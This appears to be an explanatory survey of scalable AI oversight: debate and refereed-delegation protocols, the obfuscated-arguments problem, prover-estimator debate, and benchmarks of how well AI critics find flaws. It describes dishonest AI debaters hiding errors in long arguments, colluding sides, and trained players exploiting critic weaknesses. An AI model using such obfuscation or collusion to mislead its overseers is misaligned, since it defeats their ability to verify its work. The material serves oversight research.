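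Suppose the program takes 1,048,576 steps. Both companies start from the same state and end in different ones, so they must diverge at some first step. The referee asks each for a fingerprint of the program's state after step 524,288. The fingerprint is a short code designed so that nobody can feasibly find two states that share one. The companies diverged in the second half if the fingerprints match, and in the first half if they don't. The referee then asks for fingerprints at the midpoint of that half, and so on. Twenty halvings leave one step, with a starting state that both companies accept and two different results. The referee carries out that step and rejects the company that got it wrong.

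The client gets the right answer as long as one company is honest, even if nine others conspire to give the same wrong answer and would win a majority vote. Canetti and his colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and reported in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) that it was practical on real cloud servers.

The fingerprints also stop a dishonest company from changing its story as the referee gets closer to an error. A similar rule helped the judge in the image experiment in "AI safety via debate", where accuracy with six pixels was 88.9% when the liar had to name a false digit in advance and 74.4% when it didn't.

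*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. The referee finds the training step where two providers diverge, then the single operation within it, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The paper compares this with positive verification, in which one provider supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly. Producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, whereas refereed delegation takes less than ten times as much. The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest, but accepts a wrong one if all of them are dishonest. If they all return the same wrong answer, the referee never examines the computation.

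Some facts can be settled only by an experiment, and a version of the method works for those too. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction means synthesising the proteins and imaging them. Two competing provers, at least one of them honest, report what the experiments would show. When they disagree, the researcher runs one of the disputed experiments and from then on relies on the prover who was right. In the simplest setting, a single experiment is enough to choose a model whose error rate is almost certainly at most, say, 1.01 times the better model's (10.1% if the better model's is 10%). With only one prover, the researcher would have to run nearly every possible experiment. However, the guarantee is only relative to the better model, which may itself be too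 inaccurate to use. The provers may also need to do an exponential amount of work.

### What the guarantee assumes

These theorems shift the hospital's uncertainty from the code to the critique process. They assume that the critic finds any refutation that exists and has an incentive to report it, that the judge is right about small questions, and that the claim has a definite truth value. To install the code without a pharmacist's recheck, the hospital needs p to be below 1 in 10,000, so the chance that a failed assumption had let a bug through would also have to be below 1 in 10,000.

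A computer can try every input to the original dosing program, which makes it a perfect critic of that program. But trying every input is positive verification, and so is any search that somebody has proved to be complete. Where nobody can try every input, the critic has to find bugs by reading the code, and the hospital's only reason to believe that the critic never misses one would be its record on thousands of flawed programs.

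The theorems prove that a winning strategy exists, but they do not help the hospital find such a critic. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the existence of a strategy does not imply that anyone can find it. Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes that both sides have unlimited computing power, and they acknowledge that an author much stronger than the critic might tell lies the critic cannot refute.

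Small lapses also add up in a long debate. Suppose the author's argument has one error, and at each halving the critic has a 99% chance of picking the half that contains it. The critic's chance of picking correctly through 20 halvings is only about 82%. In the remaining cases the dispute ends at a correct step, and the judge accepts a false conclusion. Refereed delegation avoids this because comparing two fingerprints is mechanical, but a critic deciding which half of a written argument is wrong has nothing similar to compare.

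The critic must also have an incentive to report what it finds. If it finds that the program doubles the dose for a newborn weighed in pounds but doesn't report it, the judge sees the same thing as when there is no bug. Debate provides that incentive because a refutation wins the game, but only while the two sides are not colluding.

In the dosing example, the judge's small question is what dose the program gives one patient, and the judge can answer it by running the program on a properly configured test machine. The judge also has to know the right limit. If the judge believes that the adult limit applies to newborns, the judge will accept a program that overdoses them, even after a perfect debate. Zhang and colleagues observe that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as correct by definition. Theorems from such analyses guarantee that the verdict agrees with the judge's answers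 to small questions, whether or not those answers are true. Wrong verdicts do further damage when AIs learn from them. Lechner and colleagues prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many times as many mistakes.

Answering other small questions is harder than running a program. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long that narrows to one inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge may still be able to tell that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. Irving and colleagues were uneasy about relying on this, and left the question of whether people can do it to experiments.

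"The program is safe for newborns" has no definite truth value until somebody specifies which harms count and how likely they are allowed to be, unlike "the dose never exceeds the limit", which is true or false once the program and the limit are fixed. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model.

Even the precise version can be ambiguous, because computers round decimal fractions and the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If a patient receives those three amounts and the limit is 0.6 milligrams, two machines that are both working correctly can give different answers about whether the total exceeds it. Arun and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks, because different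 chips add numbers in different orders. They had to write software that keeps the order the same, which slowed a small language model by about 60%.

Chance causes a more serious difficulty. Suppose the author supports the new dosing rule with a simulated month of treatment, in which a patient's kidneys are equally likely to clear the drug slightly faster or slower than average each day. A dishonest author could choose "faster" on all 30 days, which hides a dangerous build-up of the drug. The critic cannot fault any one day, since each is plausible, but the chance of the whole sequence is about one in a billion. Irving and colleagues recognized that their halving method fails for such simulations and left the problem open. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) later introduced protocols that can handle systems with randomness and require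 only a polynomial number of steps from the honest side.

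## What if no one, not even the critic, can find the flaw?

A critic can be sure that an argument contains an error and still be unable to say where it is. Suppose an AI rewrites the hospital's entire prescribing system and gives a million-step argument that the system never issues a dose above the limit. One step is false. The critic has studied many such systems and is confident that this one can issue an overdose, but each step summarises longer reasoning that takes the critic an hour to check, so checking every step would take 114 years. If the critic checks 1,000 steps at random, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

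Refutation-only critique would accept this conclusion, because "there is a mistake somewhere" is not a specific flaw. Counting this complaint as a refutation would not help, since a critic could make it against any long argument, including a sound one. Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a long one that both sides know contains an error, but neither can locate it. Questioning the author may not reveal the error, because the author doesn't know where it is either.

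### Why the judge cannot tell

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions. The judges had answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics problem, so they could follow an argument without knowing the answer. Dishonest debaters at first relied on evasion and ambiguous wording, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. One new rule let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, which exposed changes of story. But no rule stopped dishonest debaters from building long arguments whose flaw the honest side could not find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied.

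They also gave a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the arguer picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts "A" and "A implies F", which together prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true.

The author can defend each of the two assertions in a similar way. To defend an assertion P, the author picks another unsettled statement B and asserts "B ⇒ P" and "(B ⇒ P) ⇒ P". Both are true if P is true, and exactly one is false if P is false. Each round therefore doubles the number of steps but leaves only one false, and after 20 rounds the argument has 1,048,576 steps.

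A more familiar example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest author claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. Both sides know that at least one range does, but to say which one, the critic would have to break the kind of code that protects internet traffic.

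Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to fool a judge. The honest side could explain that factoring is hard and that the proof behind the quick test is easy to follow, so a critic would probably have found any error in it. The proof has therefore passed a severe test, in the sense used earlier, while the list of ranges has not. The physics arguments were more troubling because there was no such obvious difference between the dishonest ones and honest ones.

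A sound million-step argument and an obfuscated one look almost the same to a judge. In both cases the author says an error is unlikely, the critic says there is one somewhere, and the steps the judge checks turn out to be correct. If the judge starts out thinking the two equally likely and then finds 1,000 random steps correct, the probability that the argument is obfuscated falls from 50% to 49.97%. Asking the two sides how confident they are helps little. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the largest disagreement over any bottom-level step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

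They concluded that a judge can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough for someone to find a single flaw by searching at random, and those robust enough that the conclusion is correct unless the argument has many flaws. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind.

### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscation by requiring the author to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time. As in the circuit example, the critic checks every step, and the judge looks only at the one that the critic disputes. If the critic needs a thousandth of a second per step, it can check a million steps in 17 minutes.

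The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest side and the judge. In the original theorem, which showed that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the honest side could need exponentially many steps. With this method, if solving the problem takes T steps, the honest side needs only about T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge settles a fixed number of steps, however large T is.

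That result assumes that a question put to a person always gets the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also considered questions on which people disagree. Their example is an AI that reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw and predicts that 75% of human raters would agree the flaw exists. If the critic objects, the judge polls the raters, and the reviewing AI wins if the result is close enough to 75%.

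Small errors in such predictions can add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that if each prediction is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × δ, for some known number K. The judge needs a number of ratings proportional to K², which is constant if K is. But a constant can be large. With K = 1, the protocol as published has the judge draw about 20 million ratings of the one disputed step, and the honest side is then guaranteed to win only 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants.)

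The main limitation is that the author must be able to write out the full argument. An AI may have learned shortcuts from its training data that no person could follow. Suppose it solves a problem in a million steps, and justifying each step to a person takes another million. The full argument then has a trillion steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) considers expanding only the disputed parts. The author writes down its own million steps, the critic picks one, and the author expands it into a million smaller steps, for a total of two million. But the critic must now know which of the author's original steps is false, and the author can again choose steps whose truth neither side can determine.

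They also considered letting the critic test whether the author is bluffing. In the factoring example, the critic could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the author which ranges contain a factor. The critic already has the answer, so it would catch a copy that wrongly claimed to know. This works only if the critic can create problems that it has the answers to and that the author can't distinguish from the real one. Brown-Cohen and Irving found a problem, based on cryptographic hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly create such tests.

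### Human judgement as a black box

All these theorems treat human judgement as a black box. Anyone in the debate can submit a question and get an answer, but nobody can see how the person arrived at it. Only the judge's questions go to actual people, and the method's purpose is to keep those questions few. The debaters instead predict what a person would say, and the theorems assume that they predict perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate AI systems.

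In 2025 Irving argued that a theorem about oversight is relevant to AI safety only if it "relativises", meaning that it still holds when every party can consult a black box. Many famous results fail this test. One is the result, mentioned in the last section, that a judge can verify any computation in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover, provided that the computation can be turned into algebra. The algebra replaces "x and y" with xy and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The judge then evaluates the formula at random numbers, not just at 0 for false and 1 for true. Suppose x stands for "this study has a serious flaw". A person acting as the black box can answer yes or no, but can't say what follows if x is 5. Competing debaters ask only ordinary questions, so Irving and colleagues' theorem about debate still holds when a black box is added.

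Because the theorems treat human judgment as a black box, they also don't help when people are consistently wrong about something. If judges tend to believe cheerful claims, a dishonest author can steer the dispute towards a cheerful falsehood. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses how a debate protocol might partly compensate for such errors. The UK government's AI Security Institute still lists the problem among its open research questions.

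### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate is for cases where nobody can write out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) asks the critic, called the estimator, to give probabilities instead of finding the false step. The author, called the prover, then has to show that those probabilities are wrong. A critic who suspects a hidden error can say that each step is probably true but the whole argument probably isn't.

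The debate goes as follows.

1. The author makes a claim, and the critic states the probability that it is true. The author receives an opening payment, which on average is larger the more the critic believes the claim.
2. The author says whether the critic's probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. The author splits the claim into subclaims. Both sides have agreed on a rule for working out the claim's truth from theirs.
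4. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims. It can also say how they are related, for instance that exactly one of them is false. Together with the rule, these estimates imply a probability for the claim.
5. If the implied probability differs from the one the critic stated earlier, in the direction the author predicted, the critic pays the author in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the author pays the critic.
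6. The author picks the subclaim whose estimate looks most wrong, and the two repeat steps 2 to 5 on it.
7. After d splits, a person judges the one claim that remains, and the sides settle up by comparing the critic's last probability with the verdict.

The critic loses whatever the author gains. The amount they can gain or lose grows by a factor of ρ each round, so a player caught late loses more than it could have gained by lying earlier.

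If a debate splits a claim once, into nine subclaims, and ρ is 2, the opening reward is worth up to 1/4, the reward for inconsistency up to 1/2, and the final reward up to 1. Suppose the author claims that most of nine drug trials found the drug effective, and in fact all nine did. An honest critic gives every statement a probability of 1, and the author receives 1/4.

A dishonest critic might give the claim a probability of 0, which reduces the opening payment to zero. The author replies that this is too low. If the critic then gives honest estimates for the nine trials, they imply that the claim is certainly true, and the author collects 1/2. To stay consistent with its first answer, the critic must maintain that at least five of the nine trials failed. If it spreads its doubt evenly, each trial gets a probability of 4/9. The author picks any trial, a person confirms that it succeeded,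 and the author collects 5/9. Either way, the critic loses at least twice as much by lying as it would have by being honest.

Now suppose that the nine subclaims are steps in a chain of reasoning, that the claim needs all nine, and that all nine are true. The critic again gives the claim a probability of 0, but it only has to say that one of the steps is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each step a probability of 8/9. The author picks any step, a person confirms it, and the author gains 1/9. The critic loses less than the 1/4 it would have lost by being honest, even though the argument had no flaw.

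If one of the nine steps is false and nobody knows which, the same critic keeps the author's average gain at zero. The author has an 8/9 chance of picking a true step and gaining 1/9, and a 1/9 chance of picking the false one and losing 8/9.

| The author's argument | Average payoff against the critic's best play |
|---|---|
| Needs most of nine subclaims, and all nine are true | 1/4 |
| Needs all nine subclaims, and all nine are true | at most 1/9 |
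| Needs all nine subclaims, and one unknown subclaim is false | 0 or less |

The two arguments differ in stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the probability that they lead to the wrong conclusion is at most ρε. A critic has to cast doubt on five of the nine trials to overturn their majority, so ρ is 9/5. It has to cast doubt on only one of the nine steps to overturn the chain, so ρ is 9. The debate in the example allowed a ρ of up to 2.

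Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. Completeness says that if the author can answer every subclaim that comes up, and its argument is ρ-stable, then it can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the critic does. Soundness says that for every author there is a critic who can hold the author's average payoff to at most

s/ρ^(d+1) + η

where s is the share of questions that the author answers correctly and η is a small margin. In the example, a truthful author with stable arguments gets at least 0.25, and an author that is right 60% of the time gets at most 0.15 plus the margin. Soundness does not require stability, so a dishonest author gains nothing by using unstable arguments to hide its errors.

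These guarantees are about averages over many questions. They are meant to reward honesty when AIs are trained by debate, and a high reward in a single debate doesn't establish that its conclusion is correct. The proof of the soundness guarantee constructs its critic by starting from even odds and repeatedly correcting any mistake that the author could exploit. It uses the true answers to make these corrections, so it gives no way to find such a critic. The critic's work also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, which is a factor of 134 million for nine subclaims and about 10^89 for 99.

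The proof also lets the critic consult copies of the author. When a reader asked what happens if the author knows where the flaw is and the critic does not, Irving answered that the two must have similar knowledge and abilities.

The theorem itself had an undetected error for about a year. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, the definition of stability did not support the main result. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and corrected the definition, and they are listed as authors on the revised version from July 2026.

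Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, carried out the first full training experiment with the method. They used a one-billion-parameter model for both roles in debates over questions about long reading passages, and stronger language models gave the final verdicts. Training did not produce truthful reasoning. The players settled into strategies that exploited the critic's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou argue that the model's size was not the only cause of this failure, and that training by small adjustments does not reliably lead players to the equilibrium the theory describes. But the untrained critic sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about what much more capable models would learn.

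### A requirement on the argument

Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it must, because it cannot distinguish a true but unstable argument from an obfuscated one. This reverses the burden of proof. A critic with nothing specific to report loses by default under refutation-only critique, but in prover-estimator debate it can win by spreading its doubt evenly, unless the author has built an argument that withstands such doubt. When the author succeeds, the judge can therefore rely on more than the critic's silence, because small doubts about the argument's parts cannot overturn it.

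Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a reasonable demand. People's judgements are imprecise, so a conclusion that depends on combining many of them in exactly the right way is suspect. Rejecting such arguments makes the method less useful but not less safe. For software, they suggest that the author provide enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if the critic doubts each one. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, argued more generally that a truth has a stable argument whenever enough independent evidence supports it. Somebody must then establish that the evidence is independent. Nine drug trials that all used the same faulty blood test are no better than one, and critics who all miss the same flaws are little better than a single critic.

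The mathematics impressed Barnes, but she replied that it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument that needs every step to be correct, and she did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. In her view, the difficulty had always been recognising honest arguments that look obfuscated. Judges could already protect themselves by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but they would then reject many true conclusions. Irving agreed that the paper left open whether most questions have stable arguments.

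How much this matters depends on what AI systems know and how they know it. Barnes thought that obfuscated arguments might be hard to construct in practice, or that honest debaters might usually be able to find a compact and stable argument if they tried. Some of the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by drawing on independent lines of evidence. But she also described an AI that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. It could be right about what a sentence means but have no short argument that a person could check. She also hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters understand a subject well enough to find a faulty branch quickly. The judge could then trust a long, unstable argument about that subject if the critic reported no flaw.

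### The cheapest possible check

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. They noticed that the smallest ρ for which an argument is stable equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists already studied. This made it possible to compute ρ directly from the author's answers and the rule for combining them.

In the new protocol, the author splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true and which are false. The critic computes ρ. If ρ is above the agreed limit, the author loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same computation, so it does not need to know or even guess which subclaims are false. The author then splits that subclaim, and after d splits a person judges the last subclaim. If the original claim is false, each pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of leading to another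 false claim, so a single run exposes the author with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

Suppose that each claim splits into nine subclaims and that there are six levels of splitting, which makes 531,441 claims at the bottom. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of exposing a false conclusion depends on how the subclaims support each claim:

| What the author says at each split | ρ | Runs needed |
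|---|---|---|
| Most of the nine must be true, and all nine are | 1.8 | about 100 |
| Most must be true, and six are | 3 | about 2,200 |
| Most must be true, and five are | 5 | about 47,000 |
| All nine must be true, and all nine are | 9 | about 1.6 million |

A person judges one bottom-level claim in each run. In the first row, about 100 judgements are enough to test an argument with 531,441 of these claims. In the last row, the person would do better to check every claim once.

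This protocol removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. The new protocol's guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the critic's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on the author's, which makes that strategy harder to learn.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If the best available argument is split d times in succession, with a stability of ρ at each split, a judge must ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions to be right 95% of the time. This holds even if an honest critic helps the judge and both can see the whole argument, as long as the bottom-level questions are all different. The million-step argument at the start of this section is halved 20 times, so the judge must ask at least 0.9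 × 2^20, or about 944,000, questions, even though ρ is only 2 at each split.

A better protocol would therefore need further assumptions. Li and colleagues suggest using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the author, or some knowledge of how human judgement works. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop the critic in *How to Avoid Debate* because they doubt that two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, will always be available. Their method lets a judge verify a single AI's work if the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong, which is a special case of stability. It also works if the human answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, but there is little reason to expect that they do.

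The hospital needs to know that no dose ever exceeds the limit, and a single bad input would refute that claim. An argument that goes through the inputs case by case is therefore as unstable as an argument can be. With the original program's 1.5 billion inputs, ρ is 1.5 billion. The hospital could settle for the claim that fewer than one input in 1,000 produces an overdose. If the author says that none does, ρ falls to 1,000, and about 3,000 random checks give a 95% chance of exposing a false claim. But this is random testing, which doesn't benefit from the critic's skill. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that future protocols will use Lean proofs for the parts of an argument that must be exactly right and debate for the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

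## How reliably do AI critics find real flaws?

OpenAI began measuring AI critics in 2022, when Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could detect flaws that their critiques left out. To measure this gap, they had a model write two answers to each question and compared two ways of picking the better one. The first used the model's estimates of how likely each answer was to be flawed. The second used the model's critiques of each answer, which a person or a program then checked. The estimates picked better answers for summaries and 3-SAT, but the critiques did better on addition and a reading test.

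*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and were told to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each program. It also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. In general, the models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones.

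### Detecting a flaw and naming it

Measuring a critic takes flawed conclusions, to find its detection rate, and sound ones, to find its false refutation rate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled both in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. Experts checked the solutions and described the errors. For the science questions, they also reworked most of the flawed solutions so that a non-expert with internet access might believe them. Models from early 2025 then judged each solution and, if they thought it flawed, said what was wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the two strongest, did as follows:

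| Solutions | Flawed ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Flawed ones where it named the expert's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 78% | 0% | 66% |
| Graduate-level science | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| Problems that apply a theorem | 99% | 23% | 75% |
| Programming | 98% | 3% | not measured |

In science, o3-mini rejected nearly every flawed solution, but it also rejected 45% of the sound ones. If 10% of solutions were flawed to begin with, and someone accepted only the ones o3-mini approved, 0.8% of the accepted solutions would be flawed.

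A judge in refutation-only critique would check the flaw that o3-mini named instead of following its verdict. This judge would accept the sound solutions but could be sure of catching only the 62% of flawed ones for which o3-mini named the expert's error. About 4% of the accepted solutions could then be flawed, five times the previous share. The judge might do better, because o3-mini got credit only for naming the *first* error, and a complaint about a later error can be just as valid. Even a model shown the correct solution next to the flawed one agreed with the expert about the first error only 74% of the time.

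Models differ more in how well they name errors than in how well they detect them. GPT-4o was about as good overall as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but it named the error an expert had identified in only 41% of the flawed solutions, compared with 65% for Claude.

Critics did worst on arguments that reached a true conclusion by bad reasoning. Recchia and colleagues collected arguments that were right about whether a program worked but wrong about why. The best model identified the expert's objection in 24% of them and a human programmer did so in 26%, so the experts may have disagreed about what counted as the main fault. Still, critics provide weaker evidence that an argument is sound than that its conclusion is true.

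The REFUTE benchmark, introduced in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025), was a stricter test. It used 324 wrong programs from online contests, leaving out any that a minute of random testing could break. The critic had to produce an input on which the program fails, and a computer checked it against a correct program, so a false objection could not count as a success. The best model in early 2025, again o3-mini, found such an input for fewer than 9% of the programs, although it could solve about 48% of the problems itself, judging by its contest rating. Showing it a correct program barely helped. The score is now badly out of date, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that can solve a problem can also refute a wrong solution to it.

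### What newer critics miss

Recent models still miss many subtle flaws. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,858 pairs of designs for machine-learning experiments. Each pair contained a design from a published paper and a copy with a single planted flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The median design had about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of the words. Models had to pick the sounder design in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%.

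Many of the errors came after a model had noticed the problem. One flawed design left failed runs out of a success rate. The model called this a red flag when it saw the designs in one order, but praised the same choice when the order was reversed. Other models accepted a flaw because it was standard practice or openly disclosed. Two models improved when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw, and improved further when they learned what kind. An overseer may therefore learn more from a critic by asking about one type of error at a time than by asking whether the work is sound.

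An overseer usually has only one design to judge, without a sound version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues simulated this by having models rate each design separately from 0 to 100. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 rated the original above the flawed version 68.8% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. When it could see both designs, it had picked the original in more than 85% of single comparisons. A flawed design can score lower than the original and still score high enough to pass, so the 68.8% figure doesn't measure how often the model would detect a flaw.

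The researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which lowers all these scores. Human reviewers also estimated that about 14% of the planted flaws were invalid or debatable. On the other hand, the researchers regard their scores as optimistic because real proposals can have several interacting weaknesses.

AI critics of code can run tests as well as read, but they still miss many errors. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches (small changes meant to fix a reported problem) that looked right but were wrong. Opus at medium effort passed 47% of them, and Haiku at high effort passed 51%. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared reviewers on a benchmark of code changes with known issues. OpenAI's Codex found 5% of the issues, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 13% to 29%, depending on the model it used. The comparison comes from the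 developers of a competing tool, which found 12% to 20%.

AI critics can also find flaws that people would not have looked for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had read the papers' code. One said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code, where the AI had found a problem that could invalidate the paper's core data. Such critics can add to human review even if they miss half of all flaws, as long as they find the ones people overlook.

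### False refutations

A critic that reports too many false flaws can make its true reports useless. Agarwal (2026) recounts in *Refute-or-Promote* that the software project curl ended its bug bounty after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, so maintainers had to investigate more than 20 reports to find one real bug. Human reviewers can be far more accurate. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), two coders checked 1,987 substantive comments that human reviewers had made on instruction files for AI agents and found that only 25 were wrong.

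AI judges can be too willing to uphold an objection, which matters if an overseer with too many reports to check hands them to another AI. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one model propose counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts and another revise the definitions in response, over repeated rounds. Five people trained in philosophy or linguistics judged 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5 itself accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 cases where a person and the model disagreed, the model had accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

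One counterexample to a definition of "game" described children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it, appealing to the views of developmental psychologists, but four of the five people said that make-believe without rules is not a game. The experts often disagreed with each other too, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard. But Opus was consistently more lenient than they were, and it was judging objections that the same model had written.

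False objections can also damage the work under review. In 50-round chains with a mix of models, the share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. The critics had to produce a counterexample every round, even after the good ones had run out. The definition writers kept responding, and the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, with no gain in accuracy after the second round. The fact that a critic objects provides no information if it must always object, so an overseer should let critics report that they found no flaws.

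Adding reviewers does not necessarily remove false refutations. Agarwal ran a 31-day search for defects in widely used software, in which some AI agents proposed flaws and others tried to disprove them. In an early attempt, the agents reported a nonexistent security flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. All ten dedicated reviewers, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, agreed that the flaw was real.

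The supposed flaw was a "padding oracle". Some encrypted messages contain filler, called padding, in a fixed format. If a program responds differently depending on whether an altered message decrypts to valid padding, an attacker can gradually work out the secret by sending many altered messages. The agents assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid padding yields a wrong key. The wrong key fails the next check and produces the same response as invalid padding, so the attacker learns nothing. Another AI agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled the software, ran three test cases and found that the responses were identical.

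This was a false refutation of the claim that OpenSSL was secure on this point, and a judge who decided by counting votes would have upheld it. Afterwards, Agarwal required a successful test before reporting any security flaw. But tests can also mislead, and one program meant to demonstrate a leak in another library turned out to be detecting its own calculation.

### When a cautious reviewer says nothing

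A developer can reduce false alarms by having the critic report only flaws it is confident about. OpenAI did this with the code reviewer that checks every proposed change to its internal software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that engineers ignore a noisy reviewer, so they deliberately gave up some detection to make its comments more trustworthy. They weigh the value of a comment as

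c × S − V − (1 − c) × F

where c is the chance that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the harm done by a false alarm.

Suppose a bug would take four hours to fix later, checking a comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm wastes another half hour. A comment is then worth making only if it has more than a 22% chance of being right. If a reviewer follows this rule and makes no comment, it rated nothing more than 22% likely to be a bug, but it might have rated every line 20% likely. For the hospital, where a missed bug could injure patients, catching one might be worth 1,000 hours of work, and by the same formula the reviewer should report anything with a chance above 0.1%. A reviewer tuned for ordinary software would therefore leave out many possible bugs that the hospital needs to know about.

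*SWE-Bench++* (2025) gives detection and false alarm rates for AI reviewers of automatically generated programming tasks. The last column below comes from applying Bayes' theorem to these rates, assuming that one task in ten is flawed.

| Reviewer | Flawed tasks flagged | Sound tasks flagged | Chance that an unflagged task is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 15% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 42% | 2.2% |
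| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 62% | 2.2% |

GPT-5 raised the fewest false alarms, but when it didn't flag a task, the chance of a flaw fell only from 10% to 7.6%. The absence of a flag from Claude Sonnet 4 was much stronger evidence that a task was sound, but Claude also flagged most of the sound tasks. The absence of a flag from Gemini was equally strong evidence, and Gemini raised fewer false alarms than Claude, so the choice of reviewer matters as well as the setting. A senior human reviewer did better than Gemini on both measures, flagging 99% of the flawed tasks and 31% of the sound ones.

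Better tools and training can reduce both missed flaws and false alarms. OpenAI's reviewer caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the whole codebase and run programs, instead of seeing only the changed lines. Any given reviewer must still trade missed bugs against false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues use automated checks to train models, they accept more false alarms to catch more bugs, because a false alarm in training does not waste an engineer's time.

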